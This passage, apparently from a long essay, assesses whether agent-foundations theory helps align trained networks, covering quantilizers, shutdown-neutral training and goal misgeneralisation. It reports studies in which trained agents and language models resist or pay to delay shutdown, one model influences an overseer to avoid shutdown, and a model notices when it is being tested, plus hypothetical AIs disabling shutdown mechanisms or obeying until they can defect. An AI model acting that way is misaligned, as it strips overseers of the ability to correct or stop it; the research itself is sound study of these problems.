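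Dewey estimated that a mature theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He then halved the figure because he expected AI that learned to reason from human examples and feedback to solve most of the alignment problem. The outside reviewers he consulted, including seven computer science professors, mostly saw little potential in the work. He still favoured funding some of it, since few others would do it if MIRI stopped.

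Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers were already using. He preferred comparisons with Shannon, Turing and the mathematics of probability. He also expected a better understanding of reasoning to help designers avoid many failures at once, rather than expecting each open problem to correspond to one failure. That may be true, but a benefit spread over hundreds of design decisions is very hard to observe, so the reply doesn't supply what Dewey searched for and failed to find. Dewey's alternative has also had the better record since then. Chat assistants learn from human examples and feedback, though their alignment is still imperfect.

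Commenters on *Agent foundations* made the same criticism in 2025. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory and took its lack of testable predictions about current systems as a sign that its idealised models were irrelevant. An anonymous critic quoted Soares's expectation that the first artificial minds will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If Soares is right, a theory that doesn't cover messy minds like ours won't cover the first powerful AI either. This is a strong point because it relies on what the field's own supporters expect.

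According to the critic, Wentworth's work on natural latents is among the most concrete in the field, but he once tried to close the gap between theory and practice quickly by building a product, and failed.

Some insiders agree with the critics. In a 2026 discussion, an early contributor, credited with the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, said agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI that companies are now developing. The contributor enjoys it as mathematics and philosophy but dislikes seeing it oversold. Others reject the demand for experiments. In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 calls the slogan that the field "needs empirical grounding" a meaningless compromise.

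### What would count as an answer?

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sort the claims people have made about how this kind of theory could make AI safer. A modest claim is that the theory clears up confused concepts, so that engineers recognise problems sooner. A much stronger claim is that it will become precise enough for engineers to build an agent from it.

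David Manheim has defended the modest claim, arguing that many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier. His examples include goal misgeneralisation, which he traces to earlier thinking about Goodhart's law, and attempts to detect deception by reading a network's internal workings. One reader objected that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law wasn't mathematical, so it couldn't show the value of mathematics. Manheim replied that the reader was defining "mathematical" too narrowly, and that the same group had done both kinds of work.

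His answer is fair to the people involved, but it changes the claim, because warnings in plain English may have been useful even if no theorem was. Another participant in the 2026 discussion argued in defence that only a handful of people have ever seriously tried to build a physics-like theory of intelligence, while deep learning has absorbed enormous effort. That would explain the lack of usable results so far, but it gives no reason to expect them later.

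We can judge the record more strictly by asking, for each result, whether the theory came before the observation, whether anyone uses it to change what a network does, and whether its guarantee still holds when the network becomes more capable.

### Predicting what networks contain

One critic's demand, for predictions about current systems, has at least two partial answers. Neither concerns goals.

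Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, offered one of them in the comments on *Agent foundations*. AIXI's preference for simpler environments comes from the universal distribution, which gives each program that could have produced the data a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Wyeth predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from this distribution without any extra training, and apparently they are. He added that Peter Bloem had found that training a network on similar sequences first makes it better at predicting text.

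Wyeth himself calls the connection very loose. Bloem's result does change a network's behavior, but it makes the network more capable rather than better aligned.

The other answer comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues used it to predict a shape in the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

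Suppose a machine has hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the machine is in, but can hold a probability for each state and revise it as symbols arrive. If b(i) is the probability of state i, and T(i, x, j) is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j, then after seeing x the observer's new probabilities are

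b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, x, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) T(i, x, k).

For example, suppose an observer thinks a machine is equally likely to be in state A or state B. The machine prints "0" 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, so on seeing "0", the observer gives A a probability of 80%. If the machine then has a 10% chance of switching states, the probability that it is now in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

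Shai and colleagues used a machine with three hidden states. The probabilities of the three states add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each sequence of symbols leads to a point, and for this machine the points form an intricate fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol, without giving it the hidden states or the formula.

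They then recorded the activity in the network's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They looked for a flat two-dimensional slice of this activity that matched the triangle. The slice they found closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was better when the network predicted symbols more accurately.

The researchers had worked out a very particular shape in advance, and an arbitrary network would be unlikely to contain it, even though fitting a slice to a large set of numbers gives them some freedom to find what they are looking for. The result also goes beyond the training task, because the network kept track of differences between sets of beliefs that imply the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones.

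This is a case where mathematics predicted what was inside a trained network before anyone looked. It is a borderline example of formal agent theory because the observer in the formula only makes predictions; it has no utility function and chooses no actions. Like the theorem that capable agents must contain a model of their environment, the result supports the view that training produces accurate beliefs, but it doesn't show what a system will do with them.

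The result doesn't change a network's behaviour either. It might help engineers read an AI's beliefs, but the researchers knew this machine's hidden states because they had designed it, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human language. If a more capable network predicts better, the formula should describe its beliefs more closely, so the theory could become more accurate as AI improves. Engineers would still have to work out which states the beliefs were about.

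### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer was an early attempt to design an agent that would be safe even with the wrong utility function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If that agent looks for the most profitable plan, it may well find one that crashes the market. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, such as the trades a human trader might make and how likely each is. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent.

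Let b(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution. The quantilizer keeps the top fraction q and discards the rest. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Its own probability for any action, p(a), is then b(a)/q or zero. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, it follows that

Σ p(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a) h(a).

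A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the base distribution. If a human trader's action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's action has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

The inequality holds for every harm h, including dangers no one has thought of, so nobody needs to know what the harm is. Supporters of theory claim this advantage for proofs over tests. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule gave some action a probability above b(a)/q, a harm that came only from that action would break the guarantee. The best rule therefore gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

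A quantilizer also handles the heavy-tailed errors that ruin a search for the top score. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of a million options was worth only about 0.03 on average. A random pick from the top 1% is worth about 0.6, and stays near that even if the agent searches a billion options. When the errors are normally distributed, however, the same quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of searching further. It gets about 1.9, while an agent that takes the top score out of a million gets 3.44.

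Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose the agent makes many choices, each with the risks given above, and that the risks are independent.

| Number of choices | Risk from a human trader | Highest possible risk from a 1% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |

The risk is even greater for plans that are dangerous only as a whole. Suppose a catastrophe takes three unusual steps, and a person would take each of them 1% of the time. The person would complete all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that picks afresh from the top 1% at every step might take all three every time, because each pick can make a step 100 times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once would keep the risk at one in 10,000, but an agent can't plan years of work in a single choice.

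*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions in environments with a finite number of states. It also gives a reasonably fast procedure for finding the right policy, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps, which is false for a plan whose steps are harmless individually but harmful together.

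*When to use quantilization* examines another assumption, that whatever the designers left out of the score can only make things worse. The rationale is that designers may forget to penalise some possible disasters but are unlikely to forget the mistakes people often make. If the score also leaves out large benefits of ordinary behaviour, picking only from the top-scoring behaviour may lose them. For example, if a factory scores its staff by output alone, its top 1% might be the people who never stop to report a gas leak.

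The base distribution is also hard to obtain. A very accurate model of a particular person would nearly always predict the same action in a given situation, leaving the quantilizer little to choose between. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes.

### How language-model training compares

Developers already use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep their models close to a base distribution, that of the original network. The divergence measures the average change over all outputs, while a quantilizer limits the change in each output.

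The difference matters for rare disasters. Suppose the original network produces some harmful output once in a million times. A new network that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of only

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08.

A 1% quantilizer can't produce the harmful output more than once in 10,000 times, even though its divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, looks like a far greater change. A limit on the average can therefore allow the harmful output to occur more often than a quantilizer would.

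Developers can recover a quantilizer's guarantee by capping the reward. With a reward r and a penalty of weight β, a perfectly trained network gives each output a probability proportional to b(a)exp(r(a)/β), where b(a) is the output's probability before training. If the reward lies between 0 and R, no output can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as before. When R is 4.6 times β, that limit is about 100, the same as for a 1% quantilizer. However, gradient descent may not produce a perfectly trained network.

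A common way of using language models is an even closer match. A developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the n, so its probability of winning is at most n times its original probability. Keeping the best of 100 answers therefore has the same upper limit on harm as a 1% quantilizer. With a million answers, the limit is a million times the original probability, which gives no protection against a one-in-a-million disaster.

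Taylor's theory came before these methods became standard practice for chat assistants, but it isn't why developers use them. Developers took the penalty from earlier reinforcement learning, and choosing the best of several answers is an obvious idea. The theory lets them calculate how far such methods can go wrong.

The mathematical guarantee holds however well an agent searches or plans, since it still can't give an action more than 1/q times its base probability. That makes the quantilizer an unusually good example of what supporters of the theory want. But the guarantee only compares the agent with its base. If the base is a network, and a more capable version of that network is more inclined to do harm, the quantilizer will be too. Testers would also struggle to confirm a rate of harm as low as one in a million.

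The limit also becomes useless as people ask for rarer plans. A plan that a person would think of once in a billion attempts might need a q of about one in a billion. The harm could then be up to a billion times the base level, so a one-in-a-million risk could become a certainty. People want a superhuman AI largely for such plans.

### Predicting which learners will resist shutdown

Quantilizers limit how far an agent can go, while other researchers have used theory to decide how to train one. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied which learning methods would teach an agent to avoid interruptions. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent will act as well as it can afterward, so an interruption, which the agent doesn't choose, needn't make the actions before it look worse. Other methods reinforce whatever led to high rewards, so they teach the agent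 to block interruptions if it gets more reward in the runs where it does.

A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that a network using a form of Q-learning allowed shutdown, as the theory predicted, while one using A2C, a method of the other type, learned to resist it.

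In this case, the theory came first and correctly predicted how trained networks would differ in their response to shutdown. But developers generally train language models with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes A2C, and the theory favours other methods. It also shows only that training won't reward an agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still learn to avoid it by misgeneralising from something else.

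### Agents that don't care when they stop

Elliott Thornley's proposal works with policy-gradient methods. He started from the shutdown theorems described earlier, including his own, which require, among other conditions, that the agent can compare any two options. Thornley proposed training agents to violate this condition, so the theorems were useful here mainly for identifying which assumption to break.

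A trajectory is everything an agent does until it shuts down. Thornley's condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that last equally long.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories that last for different lengths of time.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. No single utility function can describe an agent like this.

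In one of the gridworlds that Thornley and colleagues built, the agent has four moves before it shuts down, and it can step on a button to get four more. Coins worth 1, 2 and 3 lie on the board. The most valuable coin it can collect is the 2 if it leaves the button alone and the 3 if it presses it. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues want an agent that presses it half the time and collects the best available coin whether or not it presses.

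Always leaving the button alone may not be safer. An agent that preferred to stop early might give something up to be shut down sooner, and it could get people to switch it off by misbehaving.

To train the agent, they have it play the same gridworld many times in a row and reduce its reward for repeating a length it has already chosen. In game i of the series, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

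N is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent plays two games and always collects the best coin. It earns 1 in the first game. In the second, it earns 0.8^0.5, or 0.89, if the length is the same as in the first, and 0.8^−0.5, or 1.12, if the length is different. An agent that always presses the button repeats the same length and earns 1.89. One that presses it with probability ½ repeats the first length half the time, so it earns an average of 1 + ½ × 0.89 + ½ × 1.12, or about 2.01.

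The agent would earn even more reward by alternating, so the researchers keep it from knowing which game in the series it is playing. Thornley and colleagues proved that, under this condition, any policy that earns the most reward over a series of two or more games chooses between the lengths as randomly as possible and collects everything it can within each. In their first experiments, simple agents learned roughly this behaviour in nine gridworlds, and learned to collect coins almost as quickly as ordinary agents.

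Those agents kept a separate entry for every situation, so they couldn't be expected to cope with unfamiliar ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them in gridworlds they had never seen. They measured randomness in bits, where 0 means that an agent always chooses the same length and 1 means that it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. The ordinary networks scored 0 and the new networks about 0.75. The new networks also collected about 74% of what was available in coins for the length they chose, compared with 64–67% for ordinary networks, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary networks did better on the gridworlds they had trained on, so the added randomness may have stopped the new networks from memorising particular gridworlds.

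### Tests on language models

In the real world, an AI's actions usually change the probability of shutdown at various times rather than fix when it happens, so choosing at random between lifespans in simple games might not seem reassuring. Thornley argues that his condition, together with some others, leads to a more useful property called neutrality. A neutral agent never gives up something it values just to shift the probability of shutdown from one time to another.

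A test in the June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows the difference. A model has to draft a speech for a mayor and can do some extra work to delay its shutdown.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Delay shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score delays the shutdown. A neutral agent doesn't, because delaying makes the speech worse whenever the shutdown comes.

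The researchers had trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions with no such uncertainty. Each question offered a better and a worse result for a short run, and a better and a worse result for a long one. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the better short result and the better long one, even for kinds of task not in the training questions. The researchers then gave the models 500 questions like the one about the speech.

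| Model | Average chance of paying to delay, before training | After | Questions where delaying was the likeliest answer, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

A model that had only learned to answer at random would have ended near 50%, and both models ended well below that. This makes the result more convincing than an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, in which a smaller model could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. Training reduced how often that model did so from 91% to 47%, which is about the rate random answers would give.

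Even after training, the models are far from neutral. A neutral agent would never pay to delay its shutdown. The trained models would almost never pay if they always gave their most likely answer, but they would still pay about a quarter of the time if they sampled answers from their own probabilities, as chat assistants usually do.

This is the best evidence so far that the theory has produced something usable. The researchers derived a reward from the theory, and training with that reward changed how language models behaved in a type of situation they hadn't trained on. Companies could try the same method in many of the training environments they already use by giving the AI a clear way to stop early or ask for more time. But both models are small by today's standards, and they answered questions about imaginary shutdowns whose costs and probabilities the researchers had spelled out.

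### Would neutrality last?

Greater capability could undermine the training. The reward produces random choices only because the agent can't tell one game from the next. In the two-game example, an agent that could tell them apart would earn 2.12 by alternating, compared with 2.01 by choosing at random. A more capable AI could therefore gain by finding clues to its place in the series. Its choices could then look perfectly random in the researchers' records even though it had planned every one.

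Neutrality also has a gap like the problem with the crane software. Suppose the model writing the speech finds a shortcut that raises its score to 4.1 after an early shutdown and 9.1 after a late one. The shortcut also happens to disable part of the shutdown mechanism, cutting the chance of early shutdown from 60% to 30%. A neutral agent takes the shortcut because its speech is better whenever the shutdown comes. Neutrality stops an agent from accepting a lower score to avoid shutdown, but gives it no reason to accept one to keep the mechanism working. Thornley and colleagues criticize utility indifference for the same reason, and they need further conditions to get from neutrality to an agent that reliably allows shutdown. One way to protect the mechanism would be to ensure that interfering with it always lowers the agent's score, which is harder when the agent is good at finding ways to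 do things that sacrifice little score.

Thornley hopes his condition will be easier to instil than good values. Developers can measure exactly how long an agent runs, so they can avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour by mistake, as happens when raters prefer flattering answers. The condition is also simple, and simple rules may carry over better to unfamiliar situations. If he is right, an AI with the wrong goals would still let people switch it off. Cullen and colleagues plan to test his idea by comparing how well different trained restraints carry over, and to try larger agents that do real work on computers. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which could make such trials more realistic.

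## Could a finished theory constrain what a network learns?

Thornley's training method changed how two small language models answered questions about shutdown, but the theory behind it covers only the question of when an agent stops. If theorists finished a full theory of agents, they could write down a goal that was safe to pursue and that an agent would keep as its abilities grew, but developers would still have to get a neural network to pursue it.

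Soares draws this distinction in his 2022 survey of alignment plans. Some goals are much simpler to define than others. A diamond is carbon atoms in a certain lattice, whereas a truthful answer depends on what its readers will take it to mean and on which phrasings count as manipulation. But defining even a simple goal doesn't reveal which goal a particular AI has ended up with, or how to change it.

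### Two goals that fit the same data

Stuart Armstrong's group built a test of this problem using pictures of faces with words written on them. In the training pictures, the word always matched the expression. A network that learned to recognize the expression and one that learned to read the word would both label every training picture correctly, but they would label a smiling face with "SAD" written on it differently.

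A toy network with only two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows how gradient descent might choose between the two. Let f be 1 for a smile and −1 for a frown, and let t be 1 for "HAPPY" and −1 for "SAD". The lettering is bold, so it reaches the network three times as strongly as the face does. The network gives each picture the score

s = a·f + b·3t.

The developers want a score of 1 for every happy picture and −1 for every sad one. In training f and t always match, so the error is the same for every picture:

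L = ½(1 − a − 3b)².

The error is zero whenever a + 3b = 1. A network with a = 1 and b = 0 uses only the face, one with a = 0 and b = ⅓ uses only the word, and infinitely many combinations of the two also give zero error.

If a and b both start at zero, each training step changes b three times as much as a, because b has three times as much effect on the score. Training ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, so the word contributes 0.9 of the score and the face 0.1. If the lettering were faint, with a third of the face's strength, the face would contribute 0.9 and the word 0.1.

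| Picture | Score after training with bold lettering | Score after training with faint lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Smile, "HAPPY" (in training) | 1 | 1 |
| Frown, "SAD" (in training) | −1 | −1 |
| Smile, "SAD" (new) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Frown, "HAPPY" (new) | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The developers used the same labels and reached zero error both times, so the boldness of the lettering determined what the network learned. If training used bold lettering, an AI that treats this score as its goal and becomes able to edit pictures can do well by writing "HAPPY" on pictures of miserable people.

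A theory of agents might explain why the face is the right thing to care about, but it wouldn't cover the lettering or the starting values of a and b, which determine where gradient descent stops. Real networks have the same weakness. Soares mentions image classifiers meant to detect collapsed lungs. Treated patients have chest drains, which are easier to see than the collapse itself. A network that learns to detect the drains will miss the patients who still need treatment.

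Larger problems leave far more possibilities open. Twenty yes-or-no facts can describe about a million different situations. If training covers a thousand of them, the number of ways to sort the rest into good and bad has more than 300,000 digits. No network would learn most of these, because they are arbitrary lists. The training method's own biases therefore rule out most of the possibilities.

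The named goal might be one that gradient descent can't reach. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) points out that gradient descent improves a network through small local changes. If a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place, the time needed to find it grows exponentially with 1,000. If each group of 50 parts helps a little, the time grows exponentially with only 50. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously or tested it. If the argument is right, training could produce a worse goal that a network can learn in pieces, instead of a safe goal that is useful only when complete.

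Richard Ngo thinks "goal misgeneralisation" is a misleading name for this kind of failure. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he writes that the problem is less that an agent generalises wrongly than that nobody has defined correct generalisation. The labels in the example don't determine whether a smiling "SAD" picture is happy. A finished theory could supply that definition, which would be a real advance, but developers would still have to get the network to learn it.

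### Building an AI from the theory

Designers could avoid the problem by writing the agent instead of training it. The goal would be a separate component, as it is for the agents in the goal-preservation theorem, and the designers would know the goal because they had written it.

MIRI once intended to do something like this. Commenting on *What just happened?*, Ngo's 2026 retrospective on alignment research, Wei Dai recalls a plan for a small team, perhaps with just one philosopher, to build a friendly AI that would repeatedly improve itself. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai pointed to statements from around 2013, which he couldn't remember MIRI clearly withdrawing, and to what Jessica Taylor had told him about its recruiting. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards an AI with a more limited task. Ngo replied that the plan would at least have failed safely,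 because its first step was to solve the theory, and if the theorists got stuck, they wouldn't have built anything dangerous.

For this to work, engineers must be able to use the theory to build a capable agent on real computers, which is where the theory is weakest. The best-understood ideal agents have unlimited computation, and a proof about what they would do doesn't provide a fast way to do it. Meanwhile, networks keep improving, and an AI built from the theory would have to match them before it could replace them.

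The designers probably couldn't avoid learning altogether either. Nobody can write down everything an agent needs to know about the world, so the agent would have to learn its world model from data. If it were built to make diamonds, the designers would then have to link the goal they wrote to whatever concept of diamond it had learned, which is a smaller version of the problem they set out to avoid.

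### Using the theory on ordinary networks

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that both sides of an older debate overlooked another use for the theory. Paul Christiano wanted researchers to prepare for "prosaic AGI", general AI that developers build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Researchers at MIRI thought such an AI probably couldn't be aligned, and as Ngo understands it, they used this to justify trying to build a different kind themselves. Ngo's impression is that both sides saw a deeper understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AI from scratch.

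Ngo thinks Christiano was right about how AI would develop, but he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align networks that developers otherwise build in the ordinary way. He suspects Christiano missed this option by treating building an AI and aligning it as separate steps. Developers can apply alignment methods throughout training, so those methods could rest on a theory of agents even if the rest of the process doesn't.

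This is a more realistic aim than MIRI's old one, because the theory no longer has to produce a competitor to neural networks. However, Ngo says where the theory would fit without saying how developers should use it. They could use it to decide how to train a network or to change the network's goals directly, but either way they would still have to deal with the kinds of networks gradient descent tends to produce.

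One reader of the retrospective asked what kind of discovery about agents could help alignment but not capabilities. Another suggested that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem had probably sped up reinforcement learning by making "reward" a meaningful idea. Ngo has said he expects this kind of theory to help alignment more than capabilities, but that he still has to explain why.

### Choosing what to train on

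The most direct use of a finished theory would be to train a network on the goal the theory identified. Soares doubts this would be enough, because an AI may gain much of its ability outside training.

A simpler objection is that an objective affects a network only through the scores it gives in situations that come up in training. Developers who reward reading the face and developers who reward reading the word give identical scores on every training picture. Gradient descent therefore makes identical changes, and both groups end up with the same network. Choosing the perfect objective makes no difference unless the developers also include cases that the alternatives would score differently.

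Armstrong's group tries to find such cases automatically. Its algorithm uses unlabelled pictures to detect that the face and the word could each explain the labels, then requests a person's label for a picture where they conflict. In the toy example, enough of these labels would teach the network to ignore the word. Armstrong hopes that AI systems could update their goals this way whenever their model of the world became more detailed. Soares considers the method a useful extra and thinks it would be embarrassing not to try it, but he doesn't see how it would get a very capable AI to pursue a chosen concept in the first place.

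A theory of agents could help by identifying the rival goals that matter most, so that developers could design cases to separate them. The main weakness of this plan is that some of these cases are too dangerous to create. For example, an AI that obeys its operators and one that obeys them until it can safely stop would behave differently only when the second could actually get away with disobeying, and by then it is too late to correct it. A simulation could replace the real case only if the AI couldn't tell it was in a simulation. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of networks, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly aligned in the company's tests, but had become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

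Under a proposal called eliciting latent knowledge, developers would instead look for the difference inside the AI. They would train a second network to report what the AI knows, including any thoughts of deceiving people. A third network would use those reports to bring out the bad behaviour during training, so that gradient descent could correct it.

Soares expects the reports to fail just when they matter. He imagines scientists scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution. They learn to read the visual cortex very well, but then one species invents language and starts thinking about topology, which the scientists' tools can't interpret. If the reporting network does keep up with the AI, it has become very capable too, and the developers then have to make sure it stays honest, which is the problem they started with.

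### Redirecting the search inside a network

If training can't be relied on to produce the right goal, engineers might be able to change the finished network directly. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He imagines that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has produced excellent tools.

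He makes two assumptions. The AI has an internal concept of something people would be glad for it to pursue, such as what its user intends. It also solves problems with a general-purpose search, which can work towards different goals. A satnav is a simple example, since the same program finds a route to any destination someone enters. The engineers then take three steps:

1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search.
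3. Rewire the search so that it looks for ways to achieve what the concept describes.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes the plan in terms closer to formal agent theory, as finding the parts of an AI that work like a utility function and replacing them with the user's values. If the plan worked, it would install a goal regardless of which goals gradient descent tends to produce. A finished theory could describe what a goal and a search look like inside any agent, and natural latents might help engineers locate the right concept.

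Soares thinks interpretability would be enough to solve the problem only under three conditions:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after a sharp left turn.
- The AI's design happens to make it especially easy to aim at a concept that people choose.
- The tools give people such a deep understanding of this unfamiliar mind that they can use them to aim it.

He doubts all three, though he supports the research and thinks it could make other plans work better. In 2022, he also saw few researchers pursuing goals that ambitious. Nanda's team has since moved to what he calls a more pragmatic vision of how to have an impact.

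Soares's second condition is the weakest step, because it depends on how the network happened to develop. In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah argued that most of an AI's skill might lie in thinking of good plans rather than in choosing between them. Suppose an AI trained to please people picks the best of ten plans it thinks of, and only one in a thousand of its plans is honest. If engineers redirect the final choice towards honesty, the AI will have an honest plan to choose only about 1% of the time.

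Wentworth replied that many shortcuts for finding plans don't depend on the goal. A program solving a maze can save time by first trying squares that are closer to the exit in a straight line. If someone moves the exit, the shortcut still works. He also described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad before Christmas and setting the rules for an online forum. People can evidently use the same mental abilities for very different tasks.

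Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge about which positions lead to a win. To make it try to end up with as many pawns as possible instead, a programmer could keep the search but would have to replace most of the knowledge. Wentworth accepted that specialised systems often beat general ones, but answered that one as specialised as Stockfish wouldn't be the general AI that people worry about.

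Shah also asked what engineers would replace, since a capable AI constantly gives its search new targets, just as someone making tea has to find the kettle and then the cups. Wentworth answered that they would replace only the outermost goal and let the AI set itself smaller problems. Shah agreed that a trained network could work like this and that the plan might then succeed, but he expected real systems to depend more on what they had learned about particular tasks.

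A theorem could settle part of this dispute. Richens and colleagues proved that every sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model. If someone proved the same for a search with a replaceable goal, engineers would know that such a search was there to find. Nobody has proved this, and an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, in which models' stated preferences had no detectable effect on their work, suggests that today's networks may not be organised this way.

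The AI's concept of what people care about could also be a problem. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) warns that this concept might exist but be very fuzzy. A commenter on *The Plan* doubts that ideas such as love and humour, which depend on how human minds work, would come naturally to an AI. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's own concepts than "human values".

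He doesn't consider the method safe enough for a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. A weak AI is also a poor candidate, since its concepts may change as it learns and the target may stop making sense. He suggests redirecting the search repeatedly during training, starting while the search process is only partly formed.

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (Thane Ruthenis, 2022) gives a reason to make the effort. Ruthenis expects methods based on human feedback to break down at a sharp left turn, but expects an AI that already has the right goal to keep it. The goal-preservation theorem supports the second expectation as far as its assumptions hold. If Ruthenis is right, engineers would need to give the AI the right goal only once, before the turn.

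At the end of 2025, Wentworth's plan was still to redirect the search. He had made some progress on identifying which concepts the physical world makes useful to any observer. He knew much less about how a network stores those concepts and called that question wide open.

### Letting AI systems apply the theory

Developers could also ask trained AI systems to use the finished theory to design their successors. People would then no longer have to work out how to install the goal. But the designing AI would have to be able to apply the theory and want to apply it as people intended. An AI with a slightly wrong goal could use the theory to pass that goal on more reliably.

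The handover is therefore the weakest step. The first AI in the chain gets its good behaviour from ordinary training and has to keep behaving well while it does extremely advanced work. In discussing the network that reports on another network's thoughts, Soares argues that understanding an unfamiliar mind might take abilities that people will first get from systems that have already been through a sharp left turn.

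People could reduce this risk by checking the AI's work. Wentworth expects to hand some research to AI if time is short, but thinks human understanding will remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop". Formal proofs would help with part of this, since a computer can check every step of a proof that a design will keep pursuing a goal G. But the computer can't check that G is what people want, or that the design in the proof matches the system that will actually run. Harms's formula for corrigibility, for example, rewarded an AI for ruining the world when people acted on their own values, so an AI proven to always follow it would have been dangerous.

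Ngo objects that making AI better at alignment research is very similar to making it better at capabilities research, so the attempt would speed up the growth it was meant to make safe. He also expects that methods for having AI grade work that people can't easily check will be good enough to train current models, but not to oversee much more capable ones.

### Not yet, or never?

The record supports the claim that the theory has not constrained what large networks learn, with small exceptions such as Thornley's training method, but it does not show that the theory can't.

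A finished theory of agents could partly constrain networks as developers now train them. It can help developers choose objectives and design cases that rule out particular rival goals, which makes some bad results less likely. But it can't guarantee by itself that training will produce the goal it specifies. In the picture example, the network learned different things in two cases with the same labels and final error, and nothing in a theory of agents would distinguish those cases in advance.

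These arguments don't rule out a theory of agents that could constrain a network. Someone who knew how lettering affects training could have predicted which feature the network would learn, and made the letters faint. A theory of how networks learn might therefore supply what a theory of agents leaves out. Engineers might also find a way to edit goals directly, or replace gradient descent with a method easier to steer.

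Critics would need a proof that covered every way of building and training an AI to rule all of this out. The impossibility results from Nayebi and from Moser and colleagues are much narrower, because they concern procedures that have to judge every possible program. Developers can limit themselves to designs they know how to check.

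## Would a theory of how networks learn hold up better?

Agent theory is meant to cover any possible agent, so it can't use the fact that developers train today's AI by gradient descent. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* (NickGabs, 2023) argues that this makes the work needlessly hard. Researchers can't observe future AI, so they have to make assumptions about it. The more they assume, the more they can prove or measure, but the greater the risk that an assumption is false and their conclusions don't apply.

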